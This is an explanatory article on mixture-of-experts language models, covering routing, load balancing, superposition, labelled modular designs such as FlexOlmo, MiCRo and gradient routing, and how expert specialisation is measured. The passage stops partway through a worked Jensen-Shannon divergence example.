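# Whether modular architectures in language models yield interpretable components that survive scaling

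## How a language model is divided into experts

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. A conventional "dense" model uses all of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters at a time. It contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each word or part of a word. By 2026 this had become the usual way to build large language models.

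The design has also raised hope among researchers who study the inner workings of these models that, because the network is already divided into parts, each part might do one job that a person can name. People could then understand the model part by part. Whether they can depends on what an expert is, how it comes to differ from the others, and what pressures act on it during training.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

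A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called its hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions, so the hidden state of "bank" can reflect that "river" appeared a few words earlier. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

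Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Because the final hidden state is a sum of contributions from every component in every layer, researchers can estimate how much any one component contributed to a given token's score. The estimate is inexact because the model rescales the sum before applying the unembedding.

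A feed-forward network consists of neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a version in which the network multiplies the hidden state by each of two matrices, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Each entry of the product is the activation of one neuron. A third matrix gives every neuron a fixed output vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

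### One token through four experts

An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N of them, each with its own parameters. The router is usually one matrix, W, with a row for each expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state x gives a score sᵢ for each expert i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and does not run the others. Each chosen expert i receives a routing weight gᵢ based on its probability, every other expert has a weight of zero, and the output is the weighted sum

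y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Designs differ over the weights. Some use the probabilities as they are. Others, as *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) sets out, rescale them so that the weights of the chosen experts sum to 1.

In a simplified example, a layer has four experts, two of them active, and the hidden state of "bank" is just two numbers, x = (2, 1). The rows of the router matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, 1). The third row, for instance, gives expert 3 a score of −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0.

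| Expert | Score | Probability | Rescaled weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 | (4, −1) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | not computed |
| 4 | −1 | 0.032 | 0 | not computed |

The layer's output is 0.731 × (1, 3) + 0.269 × (4, −1), or about (1.81, 1.92). Adding this to the residual stream moves the hidden state from (2, 1) to about (3.81, 2.92). If the raw probabilities were used as weights, the output would have the same direction but be about 12 per cent shorter.

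Each score measures how far the hidden state points along one row of the router's matrix. The router has no list of topics, so if the tokens that reach an expert share a subject, it is because earlier layers gave them similar hidden states.

Real layers have many more experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a model with 128 experts in a layer and eight active per token, so only about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are used at a time. One of the 128 is a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of the router's scores. Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the total, so a smaller figure means sparser routing. It is 8/128, or about 0.06, for this model and 0.5 for the four-expert example.

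### Experts as a way to save computation

Designers adopted experts because an expert that does not run requires no arithmetic. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, brought the sparse version of the layer to language modelling. They trained models with between 4 and 4,096 experts, always with four active, so each model did about 8 million multiplications and additions per token. The four-expert model performed about as well as conventional models that used the same amount of computation. With 4,096 experts, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 24 per cent lower.

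*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the method to one active expert per token. Its models trained up to seven times faster than dense ones on the same computing resources, and the largest had more than a trillion parameters. The stated aim was to raise the parameter count without raising the computation per example. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the experts in their trained models tend to specialise by syntax and meaning, but they had not set out to build experts that people could interpret.

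### The load-balancing loss

Training such a layer can easily go wrong because the router and the experts learn together, and each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. An expert that starts out slightly ahead receives more tokens, improves faster, and then receives even more. Shazeer and colleagues found that the router tended to settle on the same few experts for everything. *Sticky Routing* (2026) notes that the other experts then fail to develop useful representations, so their parameters contribute nothing to the model.

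The standard remedy is a penalty that training adds to the prediction error. In the form that Fedus and colleagues gave it, the load-balancing loss is

L = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i (with several active experts, the fraction of all assignments), Pᵢ is the router's average probability for that expert over the batch, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and perfectly even use, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, and N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ is 1. If Pᵢ equals fᵢ, the sum rises to 2.08 when one expert takes 70 per cent of the tokens and the others 10 per cent each, and to 4 when one expert takes them all. The fractions fᵢ result from a hard choice, so training cannot adjust them smoothly. Training adjusts Pᵢ instead, and the penalty lowers the probabilities of the busiest experts most strongly. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down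 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main task.

Balance also matters for the hardware. Different experts sit on different chips, and a chip with too many tokens delays the others. In the Switch Transformer, each expert could take a fixed number of tokens, and any extra tokens skipped the layer. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may need its experts to specialise unevenly, while the hardware runs best on an even load, and too large an α makes load balancing interfere with learning.

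Load balancing makes it harder to match experts to human concepts, which vary in how much of the training text they fill. If 128 experts share the load evenly, each gets about 0.8 per cent of the assignments. A topic that fills 5 per cent of the text would then have to spread over several experts, and one that fills 0.01 per cent would have to share an expert with other material. Real loads are not perfectly even, but training pushes them in that direction.

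An alternative called loss-free balancing replaces the penalty with a small bias, which is added to each expert's score before the top-k choice and adjusted according to how many tokens the expert has been receiving. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still describes the penalty as the dominant method. Both methods rely on totals over many tokens, and *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that such totals don't show which expert would have predicted a particular token best. They also don't show whether an expert's tokens have anything in common that a person would recognise.

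### Superposition and the hope for readable experts

Researchers hoped that experts might be interpretable because individual neurons can be hard to interpret. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A person who knows only that this neuron is active cannot tell whether the image shows a cat or a car.

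*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It treats a feature, roughly a property of the input such as "this text is in German", as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, with some interference between them, which is called superposition.

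Their smallest demonstration represents five features in two dimensions. When all the features are usually present, the trained network keeps the two most important and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, the network keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives 0.31, and a reading along either far one gives −0.81. A function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81 readings. The 0.31 readings remain, but they cause little error when features are rare, because two features seldom occur together.

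In a larger experiment that linked this to neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, some neurons began to serve several, and once each feature appeared only one time in a thousand, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The networks were tiny and the data artificial. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks, although language does contain a great many rare features.

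Dividing a model into experts may reduce superposition, in which features share neurons because the network has too few. The main constraint on a large model is computation, and an MoE can hold many more neurons for a similar amount of it because only some of them run on each input. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that neurons for German need not run on French text. With more neurons available, fewer features should have to share. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists MoE among the designs that are transparent by construction because routing leaves a traceable path through the network, though this path records only which experts ran, not what they did.

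The problem that experts might solve is now in dispute. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the confusing neurons in early image models came mostly from fixable design flaws rather than superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and sees roughly the same pattern in MoE models. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how "one job" is defined. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found ordinary neurons to be better units of analysis than their reputation suggested.

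Part of the disagreement is about whether to interpret a component by its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but does one thing if judged by its effect on the output. The same choice arises for whole experts and affects how specialisation is measured. If the neurons of dense models are mostly readable already, there is less for sparse routing to fix than Elhage and colleagues supposed.

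### Tools for looking inside

Five methods supply most of the evidence about experts.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a model's activations. A researcher trains it to tell text that contains some concept, such as LaTeX code, from text that doesn't. A k-sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If it succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept. A probe finds correlations, so it can detect information that the model never uses.

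A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions, called SAE features, often match single concepts. The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, and training one for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute.

The logit lens multiplies a component's update, such as an expert's output, by the unembedding matrix, as though the model ended there, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. The results are noisy in early layers because hidden states there are still far from the form that the unembedding matrix is trained to decode.

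Ablation means switching off part of a model and measuring how much worse the model performs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert-neuron activations in the MoE model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then allowed 23 open models the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and counted the neurons each had to keep. In all four dense families tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model kept about twenty times as many per token as the smallest, so a person trying to explain one of its predictions would have more neurons to examine.

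In the automatic labelling procedure of Herbst and colleagues, an "explainer" model receives the 20 text passages on which an expert contributes most and writes a one-sentence label. A "scorer" model then receives the label with 20 new passages, ten on which the expert was active and ten on which other experts in the layer were, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether each passage fits. The label's F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where the precision P is the fraction of "yes" answers that are right and the recall R is the fraction of the expert's ten passages that get a "yes". A perfect label scores 1. A scorer that answers "yes" to all 20 passages has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67 without using the label. A score of 0.8 is therefore only 0.13 above what a scorer can reach by ignoring the label.

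All of these methods can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests produced plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained parameters. A neat label for an expert is therefore weak evidence of what the expert does until someone has compared it with what the same method finds in an untrained network.

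### The claim in three premises

An expert is a kind of module, which is a separately stored part of a network that an engineer can switch on, remove or replace as a unit. The claim that modular language models stay interpretable as they scale requires three things to be true.

1. Module boundaries become boundaries of function. Removing an expert should then damage one ability and leave the others alone. Neither the prediction error nor the load-balancing loss requires this, so it has to emerge by itself or designers have to build it in.
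2. A person can describe that function in full. A label that fits an expert's 20 strongest passages may miss most of what the expert does on ordinary text. Experts also act together, and a layer that picks 8 out of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion different selections.
3. Both of these hold as models grow. Models can gain parameters, experts or training data, and the effects need not agree. Additional experts could each take a narrower slice of the text, while additional data brings in rare features that have to fit somewhere.

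## What designers intend a module to contain

If "module" meant "a part with one function", module boundaries would be boundaries of function by definition, and there would be nothing to test. The definition of a module as a separately stored part that an engineer can switch on, remove or replace therefore leaves function out. In practice it comes down to three conditions:

- It has a fixed boundary. An engineer can list its parameters without first studying what the network has learned.
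- It is selective. The model runs it, or trains it, on some text and not on other text.
- It is removable. The rest of the network still runs without it.

An expert in a mixture-of-experts layer meets all three criteria. A whole layer does not, because every token passes through every layer. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, also does not meet all three. It has its own parameters and an engineer can delete it, but a conventional model runs and trains all of its heads on all text. A circuit is a set of heads and neurons, often spread over many layers, that together carry out some task. Researchers draw its boundary after training, and two circuits can share neurons. A cluster is a set of neurons or experts that an algorithm groups after training because they respond to similar text, and a different algorithm may produce different groups.

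Gao and colleagues point out that experiments on the inner components of a finished model can establish what a component does, but the results are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Modules are larger and have clear boundaries, but those boundaries don't establish what the modules contain.

### A medical expert that learns grammar

Suppose a designer trains one expert only on medical text and calls it the medical expert. The expert will also learn some English grammar, because predicting medical text requires it. For example, to predict "are" after "The patients in the ward", the expert must know that the verb agrees with "patients" and not with "ward".

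In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world and draws on reasoning and factual knowledge. The two are separable in people. The brain's language network responds when someone reads sentences but not when they do arithmetic, and some patients who have lost nearly all language can still play chess. Mahowald and colleagues suggest that a model with humanlike mastery of both might need separate machinery for formal competence. Training an expert on a single subject, such as medicine, does not create that separation, because every medical sentence uses both kinds of competence.

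The medical expert is still a module, since none of the three conditions is about content. But the label "medical" describes the expert's training text accurately and its contents only in part, because the expert has also learned grammar. An engineer who deletes the expert may not notice this. If other experts have learned grammar too, the model stays fluent and loses only medical knowledge, because deletion measures only what this expert alone supplies. Routing every token to the expert instead would measure everything it can do, including handling ordinary English. A clean result from deletion is enough to establish boundaries of function, but a full description of the module has to include the grammar.

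A labelled module can therefore differ from what its designers intended in two ways. It can contain more than its label describes, or the labelled content can also spread to the rest of the network, so that deleting the module does not remove the ability.

### Who decides what goes in

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, training alone determines what each expert learns. The same is true of ModuleFormer, which adds training penalties that encourage specialisation without subject labels, and of Monet and MoE-X, which are designed to produce one concept per expert. EMO weakly guides what experts learn by restricting all the tokens of a document to the same pool of experts.

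Other designers decide the contents themselves, by labelling text or by assigning parts of the network to particular jobs in advance. These designs are the most favourable test of the interpretability claim. If modules do not take on separate functions when a designer enforces the boundaries between them during training, there is little reason to expect them to do so when nobody does. Designers have tried four kinds of content: subjects, word senses, cognitive skills, and capabilities that a developer may want to remove.

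### Subjects

The oldest of these designs is DEMix, which Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2021. It sorts the training text by subject and gives each subject its own expert in every layer. Switching off a subject's experts gives roughly the model that training without that subject would have produced. Branch-Train-MiX starts from several complete models, each trained on its own subject. It turns their feed-forward networks into the experts of a single model, averages their remaining parameters, and then trains the merged model on all the data. That last stage exposes every expert to every subject, so deleting the code expert no longer deletes everything the model learned from code.

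Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the joint stage. Their aim was to let organisations contribute to a model without sharing their data, and to let users leave out any contribution later. The work begins with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of general web text. Each data owner then does the following:

1. The owner builds a layer with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward network.
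2. The owner freezes one copy, together with the attention parameters, and trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data.
3. The owner also trains one row of the router's matrix. The row starts as the average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so that it already points towards text of that kind.

An engineer assembles the full model by stacking the router rows and placing the experts side by side. Each owner's expert has been trained alongside only the public expert, never another owner's, so a small negative bias on each added expert keeps the router from selecting it too often. The largest version has one public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and runs four of the eight experts on each token, so 20 billion parameters are active.

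The separately trained experts are compatible with one another because every owner trains against the same frozen public expert. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score over 24 tasks fell from 46.7 to 38.8 when Shi and colleagues left out this coordinated training. The experts are therefore replaceable only within a model built on the same public expert.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues also trained separate 7-billion-parameter models, each on one subject. The scores below are for three of these models, the public model, and the eight-expert FlexOlmo.

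| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics | Coding | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Trained further on mathematics | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Trained further on code | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| Trained further on news | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| FlexOlmo, eight experts | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The mathematics row shows that a subject label can leave out much of what a model learns from a text. Training on mathematical text raised the coding score from 1.1 to 15.8, a gain about three quarters as large as the one from training on code itself. It also raised the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 35.7 to 45.6. An expert trained on the same text probably learns much the same things, so "mathematics" would be a poor summary of what it contains. The expert would also contain a little of its training text word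 for word. Given the opening of each of 10,000 mathematical documents, a FlexOlmo model with the mathematics expert reproduced 0.7 per cent of them almost exactly, against 0.1 per cent for the public model.

The design limits leakage by training only the news expert and its router row on the news collection, so removing them is guaranteed to remove that collection's influence. When Shi and colleagues did this, news writing got worse and other tasks barely changed. However, the design does not guarantee that the ability to write news is removed too. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing although its designers had filtered news articles out of its training text, and further training on news added only 1.7 points, so most of the ability was already in the public model. The news expert also began as a copy of the public expert, so it contained general knowledge before it trained on any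 news.

### Word senses

Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, use much smaller parts. Every word in the vocabulary has a set of sense vectors, which are meant to capture its different meanings and stay the same whatever the context. As Gao and colleagues describe the design, the model predicts the next token from a weighted sum of these vectors:

y = Unembed( Σ αᵢ(x) vᵢ )

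Here vᵢ is a sense vector, and αᵢ(x) is a non-negative weight that depends on the text x. The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so it can act on each sense vector separately. The score of every candidate token is therefore exactly the sum of one contribution per sense vector.

In a simplified case, "bank" has two sense vectors. One adds 3 only to the score of "water", and the other adds 3 only to the score of "loan". In a sentence about a river, the model might weight these vectors 0.8 and 0.2, which gives "water" 2.4 and "loan" 0.6. Deleting the financial vector lowers "loan" to 0 and leaves "water" at 2.4. Few other designs make the effect of a deletion so precisely predictable. Because the weights are never negative, a vector that raises the score of "water" in one sentence cannot lower it in another.

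Designers have less control over sense vectors than the name suggests. The design ties each vector to a word, but training determines how the word's meanings divide among its vectors. The division need not follow a dictionary, and a person has to name the resulting senses afterwards. The reasoning that picks the right meaning happens outside the sense vectors, in an ordinary neural network that reads the whole context and computes the weights. A reader can see from the formula that the river sense of "bank" received a weight of 0.8, but not why.

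### Cognitive skills

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) took the module labels in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* from neuroscience. Their model, MiCRo, has four experts in every layer, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Each expert is designed to mirror a network of regions in the human brain. They start from a trained language model and make four copies of each layer, including its attention mechanism. A router then sends each token to one of the copies.

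The training has three stages. The first trains only the experts, using 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned each sentence to one of the four skills, and the sentence's tokens go to the expert for that skill. The second stage trains only the router, using the same examples. The third trains the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples without skill labels. This last stage could have erased the division between experts, but in the version based on a 1-billion-parameter model, the router's choices stayed nearly constant throughout.

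The deletion results mostly fit the labels. Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. Removing the social expert slightly raised accuracy on the same problems, which suggests that this expert had been interfering. Removing the language expert hurt performance on nearly everything. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

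As a second check, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method that neuroscientists use to find brain regions. They ran contrasting materials through the model, such as sentences and lists of invented words, picked out the 10 per cent of units that distinguished them most strongly, and counted how many were in each expert. Units selective for demanding reasoning were mostly in the logic expert. Units selective for language were mostly in the language expert in early layers, but in later layers more of them were in the world expert. The method was less successful at finding social units in the social expert, though it had only ten pairs of test materials for that skill. So the world expert also processes language in later layers, and "world knowledge" is an incomplete label for it.

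Whether the approach works also depends on how much of each layer the designer copies. When the experts were feed-forward networks with shared attention, as in most mixture-of-experts models, the same training produced the intended division in a 1-billion-parameter model but failed at 1.7 billion and 3 billion. Copying whole layers worked in a 3-billion-parameter model, the largest base model that AlKhamissi and colleagues tried. The feed-forward version may have failed at the larger sizes because shared attention left too much of the computation outside the experts, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

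### Capabilities to remove

A developer may want a model that knows general biology but cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The obvious method is to filter dangerous text out of the training data, but this works only as well as the filter. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model on the text but controlling which part of the model learns from it, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards.

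The method changes how the network learns and leaves its predictions during training as they were. After each prediction, training works backwards from the error to find how a small change in each component would affect it. This quantity is called the gradient, and training uses it to adjust the parameters. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a chosen weight at each connection:

D(v) = Σ α(v,u) D(u) ∂u/∂v

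D(v) is the gradient at component v, the sum runs over every component u that v feeds directly, and ∂u/∂v is how strongly v affects u. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection for a given text, no learning signal from that text passes back along that connection. By choosing the α values, a designer confines what the model learns from labelled text to a particular region.

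In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a model of 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely tied to "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Increasing the entry's value made the model write about California.

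In gradient routing, what a model learns from unlabelled text can also end up in the region chosen for labelled text, an effect called absorption. The labelled text creates features in that region that also help predict related unlabelled text. This reduces the error on the unlabelled text, which weakens the training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption makes the method useful when labels are incomplete. One experiment tried to remove a 28-million-parameter model's ability to predict children's stories that mention forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than discarding the labelled stories did, although it also made the model somewhat worse at other stories. In DEMix, unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest expert made the model better at forest stories, because the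 unlabelled ones had trained the other expert, which also had far more text to learn from. DEMix runs only one expert per layer at a time, so the forest expert could not absorb the unlabelled stories.

The evidence is weaker at 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and then deleted those neurons. The prediction loss rose by 1.69 on biological text related to weapons and by 1.94 on general educational text. The deletion harmed general ability more than its target, so the module held a great deal besides virology. They then trained the damaged model briefly on general text, and afterward on two of the biological documents to test how easily the knowledge came back. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biological text and 0.03 above it on general text. Virology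 was therefore harder to restore than the rest, but the module is still a poor example of one with a single function.

#### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) revised the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Blocking a gradient at a connection also changes the gradient reaching every parameter further back, and some parameters outside the chosen region can still learn from the labelled text. Their version, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero. It reserves some attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and treats each text according to its label.

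| Training text | Parameters that run | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as other text | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

This arrangement partly solves the problem of the medical expert. The unreserved parameters also run on text about the unwanted subject, and they already supply the grammar. The remaining error is mostly about the subject, so the reserved parameters are less likely to learn grammar a second time. The training in the middle row of the table prepares the rest of the model to work alone, so deleting the reserved parameters should no longer cause the general damage that appeared in the virology experiment.

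Shilov and colleagues first trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish. When some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, their method removed more Spanish than either data filtering or the original gradient routing. It predicted English better than gradient routing and slightly worse than filtering. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved parameters, as absorption would predict. The share of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, though all of these models are tiny. The set-up made some leakage unavoidable, because the table that turns tokens into vectors learned from both languages and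 stayed in place after the reserved parameters were deleted.

Their largest model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology assigned to a removable module. With that module deleted, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data that performed equally well on other subjects, even when the filter also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took 6 per cent more computation. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training on the subject, compared with 85 to 92 million for models trained on filtered data and 13 million when a standard method had suppressed the knowledge in a finished model. By this measure, deleting the module removed biology about as thoroughly as leaving labelled biology articles out of training.

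#### Larger and more flexible versions

Both methods produce a model with one removable part. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several parts. The subject of each batch of text determines which of the gradient-routed auxiliary modules run and which learn. One training run then yields a family of models with different capabilities. For example, a developer could switch on the virology module for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. The results approximate those of training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of capabilities.

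*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) applies subject labels at a much larger scale, in conventional dense models of up to 32 billion parameters. It divides the existing parameters into small blocks, and training assigns each block to a shared module or to a module for one subject. The shared score is the average similarity between the gradients of different subjects, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. A subject's own score is its share of the total gradient size, minus the average similarity of its gradient to the others'.

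In a block that handles grammar, medicine and law may both produce gradients of equal size in the same direction. The shared score is then 1 and the medical score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the block moves towards the shared module. In a block where the medical gradient is nine times as large as the legal one and at right angles to it, the shared score is 0 and the medical score is 0.9, so the block moves towards medicine. The method thus gives grammar a separate module, which the single medical expert lacked. Among the methods that Meng and colleagues compared, this one reduced prediction error the most on average, and it matched or beat the alternatives on most tests with real subjects.

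The drawback is that a block can belong partly to several modules at once, and nobody knows the assignment until training has produced it. These are not quite modules by the definition used here. An engineer who deletes everything assigned to law would also delete part of what the model uses for other subjects.

### Ambiguous labels and what they cost

One objection to labelled designs is that knowledge does not divide neatly into the categories people use. In MiCRo's training data, physics falls under logic but biology and chemistry fall under world knowledge, and another team could reasonably have grouped them differently. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so no label cleanly separates the two. Labelling is also inaccurate in practice. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that identifies 98 per cent of the dangerous text,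 but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

The other half of the objection concerns performance. Gao and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the loss that can follow from forcing a model's internal parts to match human concepts. A model free to organise itself can share parameters wherever that reduces error, and a labelled boundary prevents some of this sharing. FlexOlmo's four-expert version averaged 47.8 after some extra tuning of its router, compared with 51.5 for a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the same data without restrictions.

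The size of the loss depends on the comparison. That unrestricted model used twice as much computation as FlexOlmo, and with equal computation it averaged 46.3, slightly less than FlexOlmo. For MiCRo, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two alternatives on the same data: a conventional model, and a model with the same four copies per layer but no skill labels. With the 3-billion-parameter base, the conventional model solved 58.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems, MiCRo 57.2 per cent and the unlabelled model 51.6 per cent. Dividing the model therefore lowered the score by 6.4 points, and adding skill labels raised it by 5.6. On the broader MMLU test, the labels added only 0.2 points, with the conventional model scoring 48.6 per cent, MiCRo 45.4 and the unlabelled model 45.2.

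Defenders respond to the problem of ambiguity by arguing that labels don't have to be complete. MiCRo needed about 3,000 labelled examples to establish a division that then persisted through 939,000 unlabelled ones, and absorption lets gradient routing work when much of the relevant text has no label. Cloud and colleagues also argue that developers can make useful guarantees without understanding a whole model, if they can control the few capabilities that matter most for safety.

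This works well for removing a capability but much less well for interpreting the model. Absorption compensates for incomplete labels, but it also means that a module can contain things its label doesn't mention. For example, the number reserved for California came to represent Oregon and Texas. Designs intended for removal also label very little of the network. In the model that learned English and Spanish, about 3 per cent of the heads and neurons in each layer were reserved, and the rest were labelled only as "everything else".

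## How specialisation is defined and measured

The experts in most mixture-of-experts models are unlabelled, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. Many papers conclude that experts specialise, but they use the word in at least three senses, and an expert can specialise in one sense and not in the others.

### Three senses of the word

- Routing specialisation is how far the tokens an expert receives differ from the layer's average.
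- Functional specialisation is how far what the expert writes to the model's output differs from the layer's average.
- Causal specialisation is how far removing or forcing the expert changes one ability and leaves others alone.

Routing specialisation and functional specialisation do not always occur together in OLMoE, an open model from 2024 with 64 experts in each layer and eight active per token. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in the model's last layer that helps to close brackets in LaTeX code. It receives a wide mix of tokens, but its output strongly favours closing brackets, so it has functional specialisation and very little routing specialisation. Another expert, in a middle layer, mainly receives fragments of Asian and African names, such as "iy" and "awa", but promotes a much more varied set of tokens. Its specialisation is mostly in routing.

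An expert that closes brackets could lack causal specialisation, because deleting it would change nothing if a second expert could close them equally well. Another expert could receive an ordinary mix of tokens and still contain the model's only knowledge of chess openings, in which case deleting it would impair the model's chess and nothing else.

### Measuring an expert against its layer

The usual score for the first two kinds is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, a researcher sorts tokens into categories. P(c) is the share of an expert's tokens in category c, Q(c) is the average of that share over all the experts in the layer, and M(c) is halfway between P(c) and Q(c). The score is

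JSD = ½ Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂(Q(c)/M(c))

The measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. For routing specialisation, Herbst and colleagues count the tokens the expert receives. For functional specialisation, they count the tokens its output promotes most, according to the logit lens.

In a simplified example, a layer has four experts and its text covers three domains.

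| Expert | Code | Law | Medicine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.069 |
| Layer average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

For expert 1, the halfway distribution M is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The two sums are

0.8 log₂(0.8/0.6) + 2 × 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) = 0.332 − 0.200 = 0.132

0.4 log₂(0.4/0.6) + 2 × 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.2) = −0.234 + 0.351 = 0.117

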